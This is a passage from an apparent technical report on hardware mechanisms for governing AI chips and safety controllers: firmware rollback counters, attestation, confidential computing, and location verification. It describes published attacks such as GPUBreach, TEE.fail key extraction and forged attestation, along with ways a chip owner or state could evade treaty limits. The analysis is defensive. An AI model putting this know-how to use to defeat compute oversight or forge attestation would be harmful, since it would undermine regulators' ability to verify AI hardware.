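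| Between steps 4 and 5 | Version 8 runs, but the chip would still accept version 7 until it burns the fuse |
| Step 5, burning the fuse | The minimum reads as 7 or 8, and version 8 can start either way |

Manufacturers build parts of this order into their products. Raising a counter on Intel's Agilex 7 FPGAs requires a signed certificate, and Intel's *Programming Counter Fuses* requires customers to first update everything the counter governs and reconfigure the device. The certificate also prevents a malicious program from raising the counter to make the machine refuse its own software. A Jetson with two copies of a file protected by a version counter uses the older copy's version number to determine whether to burn a fuse.

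Petrie (2024) points out in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that a counter leaves a gap because it records only its own chip's past. Suppose the minus-sign flaw first appeared in version 6, and a spare limiter has been in a cupboard since version 5. Its minimum is still 5, so it will accept the flawed version 7 as an upgrade. The firm therefore has to raise the minimum on spare chips as well as on those in use.

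### When the fuses run out

Every increment burns at least one fuse, so *N* fuses allow at most *N* increments. Writing the number in binary does not raise this limit, because going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would mean restoring a burned fuse. NVIDIA stores version numbers for its own firmware in binary, which allows values up to 2^*N* − 1, but it burns them on the production line and software cannot change them afterwards.

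The Jetson Orin has 128 fuses for the counter that its customers control. An Agilex 7 has four security-version counters that go up to 63 and a time-stamp counter that goes up to 495. If the limiter's firm raised one of the 63-step counters every month, the counter would run out in a little over five years, and a robot arm can easily last longer than that. The chip would still accept new versions but could no longer block the ones they replaced. A firm can make the fuses last by keeping a separate security version number and raising it only when an older release has become dangerous.

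The Jetson also has too few fuses to count versions of every program it runs. NVIDIA therefore lists the minimum versions of the later start-up programs in one signed configuration file and uses the fuses to count versions of that file. In NVIDIA's example, an owner installs version 3 of UEFI, the program that starts the operating system, and then tries to replace it with version 1. The configuration file still requires version 3, so start-up stops. To bar an old version of any listed program, the owner has to raise both that program's minimum version and the file's own version number, which uses up one fuse. If the file's version number stayed the same, an attacker could restore the old file and the old program together.

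Buyers should check that these features are switched on. A Jetson does not raise the fuse counter for its configuration file until the customer burns a separate opt-in fuse. Less public information is available about data-centre chips. Petrie quotes a product brief in which NVIDIA lists rollback protection for the H100 accelerator, but could not tell how much spare fuse memory the chip has. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for customers using the Secure AI feature on servers of that generation, going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". That could mean that the hardware refuses the older firmware, or only that NVIDIA will not help anyone who installs it.

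### Recovery images and the downgrade of AMD's server chips

Suppose the limiter's recovery image is version 5, which predates the minus-sign flaw. A minimum of 8 still rejects it, because a single minimum cannot allow version 5 while blocking versions 6 and 7. The firm can fix this by re-signing version 5's code with the number 8, provided nothing else in the code is out of date.

Exempting the recovery image from the counter would be simpler, but anyone able to write to the recovery slot could then put version 7 there. Li and colleagues keep their recovery image in memory that nobody can overwrite, so any flaw found later will stay in it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the same drawback in giving AI chips a permanent fallback version. The limiter's firm could reduce the risk by writing a recovery image that can fetch a signed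 update but cannot move the arm.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors, which offer SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for cloud customers' data. In 2021 AMD disclosed a flaw in how the chips' boot ROM decrypts firmware, then stopped issuing encrypted firmware for them. But Milan has no minimum bootloader version. Shen and Qin put an early release validly signed by AMD in the recovery slot and made the main copy fail its check. The chip then loaded the old release, and the flaw let them run their own code on the processor's security core.

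AMD had prepared for downgrades by tying a secret to each firmware version. Every Milan chip signs reports that tell customers which firmware it has loaded, and the signing key depends on the security version *v*. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret *s*(255) and gives the firmware

*s*(*v*) = *H*^(255 − *v*)(*s*(255))

where the exponent is the number of times the chip applies the hash function *H*. New firmware can work out older secrets by hashing further, but old firmware cannot reverse the hash to reach a newer one. An attacker who downgraded a server could therefore sign reports only for the old version, and customers could refuse to use that server.

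This defence depended on the root secret, which Milan keeps in fuses that the firmware cannot read. Shen and Qin found that the firmware could still write to those fuses, and used this to recover the secret. They could then sign reports for any version, including ones AMD had not released. The attack requires administrator control of the server but not physical access, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand it. Shen and Qin demonstrated it only on Milan, and the decryption flaw does not affect AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 generations. Checking the bootloader against a minimum version stored in fuses would have stopped the old one from loading, but AMD cannot add that check to the boot ROM of chips it has already sold.

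### Records in memory that an attacker can replace

Some records, such as the limiter's emergency-stop record or an accelerator's usage counter, change too often to be stored in fuses. If the chip keeps such a record in external memory, an authentication tag prevents forgery, but an older copy also has a valid tag. An accelerator's owner could save the memory's contents on Monday and restore them every night, keeping the usage count close to Monday's figure.

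*Rollbaccine* (2025) studies this problem in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas meant to protect code and data even from the machine's operator. While a program is running, it can check what it reads from the disk against a value in its own memory. A restart erases that value, so the program cannot distinguish a disk restored to an earlier state from one left by an ordinary crash. If a program allows ten password guesses and stores the count on disk, an attacker can keep guessing indefinitely by repeatedly crashing the program and restoring the disk to an earlier count.

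The standard remedy is a hardware counter that software can raise but not lower. The chip includes the counter's value in each authenticated record, and after a restart it rejects any record with a number lower than the counter. Saving a record and raising the counter are separate steps, and here too the power may fail between them. An accelerator can first save its new record, numbered one higher than the counter, then raise the counter, and begin the next computation only when both steps are complete. If it restarts and finds a valid record one ahead of the counter, it raises the counter to match.

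Replacing the hardware complicates rollback protection. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) explains that a saved record may move to a new machine even though the counter that protects it cannot. It proposes carrying the old counter's value across and adding it to the new machine's counter, which starts from zero.

An attacker may also target the counter. *Hello Again* (2026) reports attacks on two laptops that kept replay-protected counters in a separate flash chip. The researchers put a small circuit board between that chip and the rest of the laptop. On an OmniBook, the board blocked increments to the counter and supplied false readings. On a Framework Laptop 13, the attack relied on a leaked key. Both laptops accepted expired security data at start-up, which the researchers used to guess Windows Hello PINs and attack BitLocker disk encryption.

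Phones keep similar counters in a protected area of their storage chips. According to *Keyless Entry* (2025), Fukami and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could lower one of these counters and restore a wiped Android device to its state before the wipe. If a limiter's counter is inside the same chip as the comparison circuit, an attacker has no connection between chips to intercept.

### Devices that never receive the new rule

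A version counter stops a chip from loading an older version but cannot make it install a newer one. A robot arm in a workshop without a network will keep running version 7 until someone brings the update. In a workshop, the likely reason for a delay is neglect, but an accelerator's owner might deliberately stay offline to avoid a stricter rule.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a new licence for each AI chip at regular intervals, with each licence setting the lowest version the chip may run. A licence is a signed file, so the owner can bring it to an isolated chip by any route. The owner can still delay a new rule until the current licence expires, which takes three months in their example. Shorter licences reduce this delay but make more work for operators. The chip must also measure time reliably. If it counts clock cycles instead, an owner can leave it idle and save the permitted use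 for later.

On a factory floor, the same scheme would stop a working robot arm whenever a licence arrived late, so the firm responsible for the limiter might reasonably prefer to send a technician instead.

### When the new version is the weaker one

A version with a higher number is newer but not necessarily stricter. Suppose the firm issues a version 9 that raises the speed limit to 1,000 millimetres a second, perhaps because a customer asked for it or someone bribed an employee. Version 9 has a valid signature and a higher number, so the chip accepts it and raises its minimum to 9. The counter then blocks a return to the safer version 8, and the firm has to reissue the old limit as version 10.

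Requiring several signatures makes such a change harder to push through. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. Replacing the whole system could take more signatures than adjusting a number within a set range.

Designers could also restrict what future versions may contain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a scheme that only allows rules to become more permissive, which would protect chip owners from abusive new restrictions. However, nobody could then tighten a rule after new evidence of danger, or force owners to repair a flaw. A robot firm might instead want a limit that can only fall, but it could not then raise a limit it had set too low.

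### Agreements between states

Rollback protection matters most when the chips' owner may want to break the rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that anyone trying to cheat on such an agreement will be a well-resourced state. Suppose several states agree to lower the maximum size of training run their chips allow. Without rollback protection, one of them could install the new rule, prove to the others that its chips were running it, and then secretly reinstall the old one. Petrie wants inspectors to see evidence that the stored minimum version has risen, because a chip running the new version may still accept the old one.

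Once no state can return to an earlier version, each has a reason to update last. After the others have installed the new rule, the state that waited is the only one still able to break it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore recommends giving each version a limited lifetime, for example three months, after which a chip without the next version locks. If the states could not agree on a next version, every chip would lock, so the proposal lets some fraction of the states sign an extension of the current one.

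These extensions bring the original problem back, because each is a fresh signature on an old rule. A state could join the others in approving a stricter rule and secretly sign an extension of the previous rule for some of its own data centres. The chips there would never have run the new version, so their counters would still permit the old one.

Requiring more states to sign an extension would make this harder, but it would also let a small group threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Inspectors could have every chip report its version, though a state might claim to have lost some chips in transit and move them to a secret data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and will not approve two conflicting versions,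 but nobody has yet worked out the details.

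## Keeping the control intact while the device runs

Secure boot verifies the limiter's bitstream only when the chip loads it, which may be hours before anyone reaches past the robot arm. The chip then runs the copy in its configuration memory, and nothing checks that copy again unless the designer has arranged for it. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The Zynq-7000's loader had a brief gap of this kind when it verified one reading of the partition table and used another. A robot arm can run for months between restarts, so its gap can last that long.

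### What can change after start-up

Most of an FPGA's logic consists of lookup tables, small blocks of memory that hold the output for each combination of inputs. Changing one bit changes one of those outputs, which could make the limiter approve a speed it should block. Li and colleagues, whose AegisSat design protects FPGAs on satellites, list radiation as a cause of such changes. Radiation flips far fewer bits on a factory floor than in orbit, but an attacker may also be able to write to the memory through a configuration port that stays open after start-up.

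The data that the limiter reads can change too. If software on the chip's processors can write to the address that holds the limit, an attacker needs only to exploit a flaw in that software to raise the limit.

The factory can also load new circuits while the arm is moving. Partial reconfiguration loads a bitstream into one region of an FPGA while the rest keeps running, so the factory could replace a vision circuit without stopping the limiter. However, the new circuit would share the chip's internal connections and power supply with the limiter.

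### Keeping other components away from the limit

The processors in the Zynq UltraScale+ include Arm's TrustZone, which divides the chip into a secure world and a non-secure world. Every request on the internal bus is marked with the world it came from, and secure memory rejects requests from the non-secure world. The firm could keep the limit in secure memory and run the diagnostic software in the non-secure world, so that an attacker who took over the diagnostics could not reach the limit. The chip's IOMMU restricts which memory addresses components other than the processors can use.

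Circuits in the FPGA logic can undermine both protections because they generate their own bus signals. Salamini, Alonso Salazar and colleagues point out in *A Design Flow to Securely Isolate FPGA Bus Transactions in Heterogeneous SoCs* that a malicious circuit can mark its own requests as secure. When several circuits share a port to the processors, the IOMMU cannot reliably tell them apart. Other components may also be able to rewrite the IOMMU's settings.

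Salamini and colleagues put a small bus firewall in front of each circuit to overwrite the security mark with the value the designer chose. Another block gives each circuit its own identity numbers, so that the IOMMU can apply separate rules to each. Firmware sets those rules during start-up and then locks them. They checked the design by having circuits attempt forbidden accesses. However, the blocks' settings are fixed at design time, so the method does not suit a partial reconfiguration that needs to change them.

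On the limiter's chip, these measures would keep a hijacked vision circuit from overwriting a limit stored in protected memory, but they would not detect a flipped bit in the comparison circuit.

### Repeated checks and watchdog timers

The chip can detect a flipped bit by repeatedly reading back its configuration memory and comparing a checksum with the expected value. This shortens the time a change can go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose each pass takes 50 milliseconds, and someone disables the comparison circuit just after the chip has read that part of the memory. At 2,000 millimetres a second, the arm can travel 100 millimetres before the chip finds the change, and it will travel further while stopping.

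An attacker who can rewrite the configuration may also be able to rewrite the expected checksum. The check normally doesn't cover working data such as the emergency-stop record, and each partial reconfiguration changes the correct checksum. According to Li and colleagues, continual self-measurement of the FPGA logic on a satellite with long communication delays is an open problem.

A watchdog timer restarts or stops a machine if it doesn't receive a regular signal. It would catch a frozen limiter, but a limiter that approved every command could still send the signal on time. Salamini and colleagues tested their design on a railway system that addresses this problem by running two copies and comparing their results. If the copies disagree, the watchdog stops the system from acting and puts it into a safe state. A robot firm could use two limiter chips and let the arm move only when both approve.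 That would catch a change to either chip, but not a mistake in a signed file that both had loaded.

### AegisSat: loading new circuits beside old ones

AegisSat, which Li and colleagues at TU Darmstadt published in February 2026, is meant for satellites that several customers share. In its threat model, the attacker is a legitimate customer who has full knowledge of the hardware, software and procedures and may upload bitstreams and AI models. The attacker wants to read other customers' data, disrupt the mission or alter the results of its AI.

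The design combines secure boot with TrustZone, bus firewalls, an IOMMU, watchdog timers and a recovery image. In the prototype, the FPGA has one fixed region and two reloadable ones. The fixed region contains the shell, a circuit that loads and connects the others. A trusted application in the secure world decides what the shell may load, while customers' applications run in the non-secure world. Loading a circuit takes nine steps:

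1. The customer's application asks the trusted application for the use of a region.
2. The trusted application confirms that the region is available.
3. The two applications exchange an AES session key, protected by RSA encryption.
4. The customer's application encrypts its partial bitstream with AES.
5. It sends the encrypted file and states its size and intended region over the secure channel.
6. The trusted application fetches the file from shared memory, decrypts it and verifies it.
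7. It gives the shell the decrypted bitstream, with the region and size.
8. The shell writes the bitstream into that region through the chip's internal configuration port.
9. The shell reports completion to the trusted application, which informs the customer's application.

Li and colleagues tried this on a ZCU102, a development board with a Zynq UltraScale+ chip. They loaded a very small image-classification circuit and a circuit that shifts bits, 25 times each. Loading took a mean of 495.21 milliseconds for the first circuit (standard deviation 8.64) and 528.21 milliseconds for the second (standard deviation 0.27). The test shows that the workflow functions. It doesn't show that the workflow withstands attackers, because Li and colleagues report no trials with forged files, malicious circuits or attempts to break into the secure world.

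Such trials would matter because step 6 can confirm that the file arrived as the customer sent it, but not that the circuit is safe. The customer may be the attacker, so the prototype also uses an existing tool to look for malicious circuits before loading. Much of the protection depends on how well that tool works.

With the limiter in the fixed region and the vision circuit in a reloadable one, the arm would stay under control during the half-second it takes to load the vision circuit. The limiter would not detect a malicious circuit loaded next to it, so it would depend on the trusted application to reject the file and on the shell to write approved files to the right region.

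### Faults caused by a neighbour's circuits

Circuits on an FPGA share a power network. If one user's circuits switch rapidly and draw a large current, the voltage drops and signals slow down across the chip. Another circuit may then store a result before the correct value has arrived. *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020), a survey, describes attackers causing faults this way without physical access, and *Deep-Dup* (2020) used power-draining circuits against a neural network on a shared FPGA.

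A disturbance can cause lasting faults if it comes while the chip is loading a circuit. *Hacking the Fabric* (2024) corrupted partial bitstreams during loading and left lasting errors in a neural-network accelerator. A cyclic redundancy check detects that attack, but Chaudhuri, Nassar and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, found another that the check misses. They disturbed the chip only while it was handling the part of the bitstream that specifies the destination. The bitstream's contents stayed intact, but the chip wrote them into a region occupied by another user's circuit.

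Chaudhuri and colleagues made 10,000 attack attempts against a group of adders and another 10,000 against two encryption circuits on a Pynq-Z1 board. The attack made adders give wrong sums. After five attempts, one encryption circuit consistently produced wrong output, while the other was unaffected because of its position on the chip. The damage lasts until someone fully reconfigures the FPGA. A product built for security might be harder to attack, because this board used an open-source loading circuit that was not designed for security and let any user see when it was busy.

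A signature check could miss the same fault. In AegisSat's procedure, the trusted application verifies the file at step 6, but the destination could still change at step 8. If the file overwrote the limiter, the limiter could not detect the problem. The arm would stop only if its motor drive needed a continuous signal to run and the new circuit did not happen to produce it. Reading back the fixed region from outside it after each load could reveal the damage.

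Some defences use voltage sensors to find the user causing a disturbance and cut off their circuit. These defences work best against long disturbances. FLARE's disturbance lasted about 200 microseconds, compared with 40 milliseconds for its predecessor's. Chaudhuri and colleagues expect FLARE to evade such sensors, but they did not test this.

Cloud providers can also screen circuits before loading them, but Chaudhuri and colleagues cite power-draining designs that passed Amazon's checks. *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment*, by Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues, proposes a root of trust on the FPGA that loads a bitstream only if its hash matches that of the screened file, so a customer can't swap the file after screening. *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration* (2026) moves part of the screening into a circuit that examines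 the file during transfer, which cut the delay from seconds to milliseconds in preliminary results.

Panoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that cloud providers usually rented each FPGA to a single customer, which rules out attacks by another customer on the same chip. The robot firm can get the same protection by keeping other people's circuits off the limiter's chip.

### GPUBreach: bit flips in an accelerator's memory

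Software can also change memory that it has no permission to write. Most computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing one row rapidly and repeatedly makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until a bit flips, an effect called Rowhammer.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it to take over an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GPU (graphics processing unit, a common type of AI accelerator) found in workstations and cloud servers. They started with an ordinary user's program. The card's error correction was off, which was the default at two cloud providers they examined.

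The researchers targeted the GPU's page tables, which determine the parts of memory each program can reach. The GPU stores these tables in the same memory as users' data. The researchers found bits that flipped easily, got the GPU to place one of their program's page tables over such a bit, and flipped it. An entry in that table then pointed to another of the program's page tables, so the program could rewrite its own permissions and reach all the memory on the card. Finding each usable bit took about three hours, but the attack itself took an average of 17 seconds.

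With this access, the researchers recovered another program's secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. They then gained full control of the host computer. Its IOMMU confined the GPU to certain areas of the host's memory, but NVIDIA's driver accepted messages in those areas without checking them properly.

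Lin and colleagues demonstrated the whole attack only on the A6000, which has GDDR6 memory. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that Rowhammer may affect four generations of its GPUs, from Ampere to Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers who developed two related attacks found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs they tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7.

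NVIDIA recommended error correction as a defence. It repairs one flipped bit in a small block of data and detects two, but it uses about 6 per cent of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10 per cent. It would have stopped GPUBreach as demonstrated, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, overcame it a few months later with a more intense attack. Three flips in one block can make the error correction produce a wrong value without warning. Two flips are detected, but the GPU takes about ten milliseconds to shut down, and the attacker's program can use the corrupted data in that time. The researchers again gained full control of a computer with an A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August.

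The driver could also keep page tables away from users' data and check every message from the GPU. Authentication codes on the page tables would reveal tampering, and memory chips could count accesses to each row and refresh neighbouring rows before any bits flip.

The robot limiter would still block excessive speeds during an attack on the planner's GPU, because its circuit is in a different kind of memory on a different chip, but it would not detect the attack. If the firm kept the speed limit in ordinary memory beside the FPGA, Rowhammer might corrupt it. A usage counter in an accelerator's main memory would be more exposed, since a program with GPUBreach's access could rewrite it directly.

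### WarpGuard: checking what a program does

An attacker can also misuse a program without changing its code. If a program writes too much data into a fixed-size block of memory, the excess can overwrite the address where the program should continue. The attacker can then run parts of the genuine code in the wrong order. Every file still has the right hash, so checking the files again would not detect the attack.

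Run-time attestation reports how a program ran as well as what the device loaded. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots and other machines that combine an ordinary processor with a GPU. Before deployment, WarpGuard maps the permitted jumps between parts of each program. As the program runs, added code records its jumps, and a separate verifier compares them with the map. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps, whose active threads follow the same instructions, so WarpGuard makes one record per warp instead of 32.

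The design also records which GPU program the CPU launched, and from where. Without this record, an attacker could replace a robot's obstacle detector with another genuine model that usually reports no obstacle. In the prototype, though, a person has to inspect these records, and the verifier does not yet check the CPU's jumps.

Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a known GPU attack on a Jetson Orin Nano, and WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump. Across eight AI models, recording jumps between functions made the computer 1.9 to 6.9 times slower, and recording every block of instructions made it 15.5 to 120 times slower. Most of the delay came from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Hardware tracing can reduce the slowdown to under 5 per cent on ordinary processors, but NVIDIA's GPUs have no publicly available equivalent.

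WarpGuard detects and reports attacks, so another component has to stop the robot. It also assumes that the operating system and GPU driver are sound, which would not hold if an attacker controlled the host, as in GPUBreach. A hijacked GPU program might also erase its own record before the verifier reads it.

On the robot's planning computer, WarpGuard could reveal a hijacked planner that the limiter would miss because its commands stayed below 250 millimetres a second. WarpGuard would not catch a change to the limit itself, because software that compared each speed with 2,000 instead of 250 could still follow the same permitted jumps. Lindenmeier and colleagues place most attacks that alter only data outside WarpGuard's scope. To catch this change, the limiter would have to check the number itself, for instance against a copy in the signed bitstream each time it approved a command.

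## Proving a device's state and location to a distant party

Secure boot, version counters and run-time checks all work inside the device, so a distant regulator has only the owner's word that an accelerator rejected every forged or outdated file. Attestation provides better evidence by having the device sign a statement about its identity and the software it loaded. The robot limiter's firm could also use attestation to confirm that a customer's arm is running version 8.

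### From random challenge to decision

Suppose a regulator requires every accelerator in a data centre to run approved firmware that counts computation. The regulator's server, which engineers call the verifier, checks one accelerator over the network:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a long random number *N* that it has never used before.
2. The accelerator's root of trust reads the register *r*, in which measured boot has combined the digests of everything the device loaded.
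3. The root of trust signs both values with a private key that should never leave the chip: *s* = Sign(device key, *N* ‖ *r*).
4. The accelerator returns *r*, *s* and a chain of certificates. In a typical chain, the maker's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs one for this device's public key. The verifier already has the maker's root public key, so it can check every link.
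5. The verifier confirms that the signature covers the right *N*, compares *r* with the values for approved firmware, and decides whether to accept the device.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old reply. Without it, the owner could save a good reply, install firmware that doesn't count anything, and send the saved reply every day afterwards. The certificates prevent a cruder trick, in which the owner generates a key on a laptop and uses it to sign the replies the regulator expects.

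For step 5, the regulator needs a current list of approved measurements and another of certificates that the maker has withdrawn, because even a report that the device loaded version 7 can have a valid signature. A regulator who doesn't hear about a firmware update in advance will reject an honest device.

A report can pass every step and still leave important things unproven. The approved software may have a flaw, as NVIDIA's driver did in GPUBreach. The measurements are taken when the software loads, so they miss later changes. The report covers only the chip that answered, so an owner could keep a hundred accelerators that answer every challenge and another hundred that the regulator doesn't know about. The report also doesn't show where the chip is or who is using it.

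All of this also depends on the private key staying secret, and Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors shows that it may not.

### Confidential computing on several GPUs

A large AI job runs on a processor and several GPUs, so a trusted execution environment for AI has to cover all of them and the links between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested such an environment on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Intel's TDX isolates a whole virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from the host server's operating system. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPUs.

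Nvidia's confidential computing mode encrypts data and commands travelling between the processor and each GPU. On the Blackwell generation it also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so older statements that the mode supports only a single GPU are out of date. A distant customer checks a signed statement from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and an attestation report from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after the certificates are verified.

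The protection reduces speed only slightly if engineers configure the software well. Serving a language model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, entirely because of encrypted traffic between them. Standard serving software sometimes lost 30 to 40 per cent of its speed. Each command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on, and unmodified software may send hundreds of commands for every step. Recording a whole step and submitting it as one command removed most of the delay.

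These figures weaken one objection an owner might raise to a rule requiring confidential computing, though a tenth of the cost of a large training run is still a lot of money. However, the mode disables Nvidia's tools for tracing work on the GPU, because they could leak protected data, so an inspector could not use those tools to check a usage counter.

### PAL*M: attesting how a company made a model

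The register *r* identifies software, but a regulator may care more about the AI model. Suppose a company claims that it removed hazardous biology texts from a dataset before fine-tuning a model on it. The regulator wants evidence, but the company doesn't want to hand over the dataset or the model.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this, built on Intel TDX and Nvidia's H100 GPU. A requester, who may be the company itself, asks for an operation such as fine-tuning and supplies the inputs, plus a challenge if the evidence must be fresh. A protected virtual machine measures the inputs, runs the operation and measures the outputs. It also collects the GPU's attestation report. The Intel processor includes all these measurements in its own report, which a protected program called the quoting enclave turns into a signed statement that outsiders can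 check. The company can give the statement to a regulator later, so the regulator doesn't need to be online during training.

Large datasets complicate the measurement. The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. It does not fit in ordinary memory, so training software fetches records from disk in random order. The disk is outside the protected area, and an attacker could change a record after the virtual machine had measured the file. PAL*M therefore measures each record as the program uses it. An ordinary hash of the records would depend on their order, so PAL*M uses a multiset hash, which does not. In simplified form, it adds up the records' digests:

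*M* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ)

The virtual machine can update *M* one record at a time, and the same records produce the same total in any order.

For the company in the example, the signed statement would link the digest of the finished model to the digests of the original model and the dataset. It would not show that the dataset was free of hazardous texts. To confirm that, the regulator would need a trusted authority to examine the dataset and publish its digest. The regulator would also have to check that the company deployed this model and not another.

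PAL*M slowed common operations by less than 11 per cent. Chantasantitam and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to prove that the protocol meets its security goals against an attacker who controls the host computer's software but cannot physically tamper with the hardware. They explicitly exclude attacks that insert devices into the memory connection or physically swap GPUs.

### Why the owner is the main attacker

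That exclusion is often reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who worries about the provider's software or an employee with administrator rights but trusts the provider to secure the building. The provider would lose business if its technicians were caught attaching probes to customers' servers.

A regulator's position is different because the owner who must obey the rule also has physical control of the hardware. Even a slow attack that ruins a few machines can be worthwhile for the owner, since one stolen key can sign any number of false reports. Attestation for governance therefore has to withstand physical attacks by a determined owner with the tools to carry them out, and the main commercial systems were not designed for that.

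Some blockchain projects have had the same problem, because they let anyone join with a machine anywhere in the world, provided it passes attestation. Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that Intel and AMD expect the operators of these machines to provide physical security, but the projects do not want to trust those operators. Defenders of the projects often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a carefully controlled laboratory.

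### TEE.fail: reading keys from the memory connection

TEE.fail, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published in October 2025, undermined that argument. A processor keeps most of its data in separate memory modules and reads and writes it over a set of wires called the memory bus. The researchers built an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets instruments observe the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools, and it worked with DDR5, the current type of server memory.

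Everything they observed was encrypted. The weakness was that the encryption, a mode called AES-XTS, is deterministic:

*C* = *E*(*K*, *a*, *P*)

The encrypted value *C* depends only on the key *K*, the memory address *a* and the data *P*, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same encrypted value crosses the bus twice. An observer who has learned what one encrypted value stands for will recognise it the next time without decrypting it.

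This is enough to recover a signing key. To make a signature quickly, the processor fills a small table with precomputed numbers. It then works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using those bits to choose a table entry. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry, then watched which ones the processor read back. Each match revealed a few more bits of the secret number, and they needed to observe only one signing operation to recover the key.

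The researchers recovered the provisioning certification key of an Intel server processor. Attestation for TDX, and for Intel's older SGX system, depends on this key. Intel certifies it, and it is then used to certify the keys that sign individual reports. The researchers could therefore create and certify their own signing keys, then sign reports about virtual machines that had no protection. Intel's system rated the machine they attacked as fully up to date, so a verifier that rejected outdated machines would still have accepted the forgeries.

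The researchers also defeated attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing without extracting a key from a GPU. They presented a forged Intel report alongside a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. A customer would have seen apparently valid evidence for both the processor and the GPU while the job ran on an unprotected GPU. The researchers demonstrated this against two applications, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for using a language model. In a governance setting, an owner could use the same method to run a prohibited training job while a regulator received reports about a permitted one.

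AMD's newest server processors, the Zen 5 generation, were also vulnerable. They prevent the host's software from reading a protected virtual machine's encrypted memory, a defence AMD added after earlier attacks of this kind. But the encrypted data still crosses the bus, and the researchers used that data to extract signing keys from a standard cryptographic library running in a protected virtual machine.

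Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps out people with physical access, and that the hardware detects an attacker who restores old memory contents. They measured speed and assumed the hardware was secure. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel and AMD gave up integrity guarantees and replay protection when they moved confidential computing from personal computers to servers. On physical access, at least, the demonstrated attack is better evidence than a description of what the system should do.

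Two other attacks came shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, from the same group, also read encrypted traffic passively, and Battering RAM, from a separate group, also used an interposer. Both worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with older DDR4 memory. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the TEE.fail attack extends WireTap to fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and to Xeon 6. It also repeats Intel's position, which AMD shares, that physical attacks of this type are outside what its products protect against.

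### Responses to the attack

The obvious remedy is for the processor to mix a counter into each write, so that the same data looks different each time it is encrypted. But the processor would then have to store and protect a counter for every block of memory. Intel's earlier SGX system for personal computers did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues regard strong encryption at that scale as a problem for further research. They expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors.

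In the meantime, some blockchain projects have begun to check whether a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. Others are building lists of processors they know are in safe places, and will refuse to send secrets to any processor not on the list. A regulator that kept such a list, and recorded which processor each report came from, could detect one stolen key being used to sign reports for a thousand machines.

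However, it is hard to list safe places when the owner is the suspect. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty could list its own data centre and open the servers inside it. For governance, someone other than the owner would have to guard the machines, or at least inspect them often enough to notice an interposer.

### Measuring distance by delay

Knowing where a chip is would also help enforce export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers buy them through companies in other countries and ship them to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the US export-control agency has no reliable way to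 know where a chip goes after its first export.

A satellite navigation receiver would not reliably prove a chip's location, because the owner can feed it false signals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. This method is less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and according to the paper it is precise enough for export controls.

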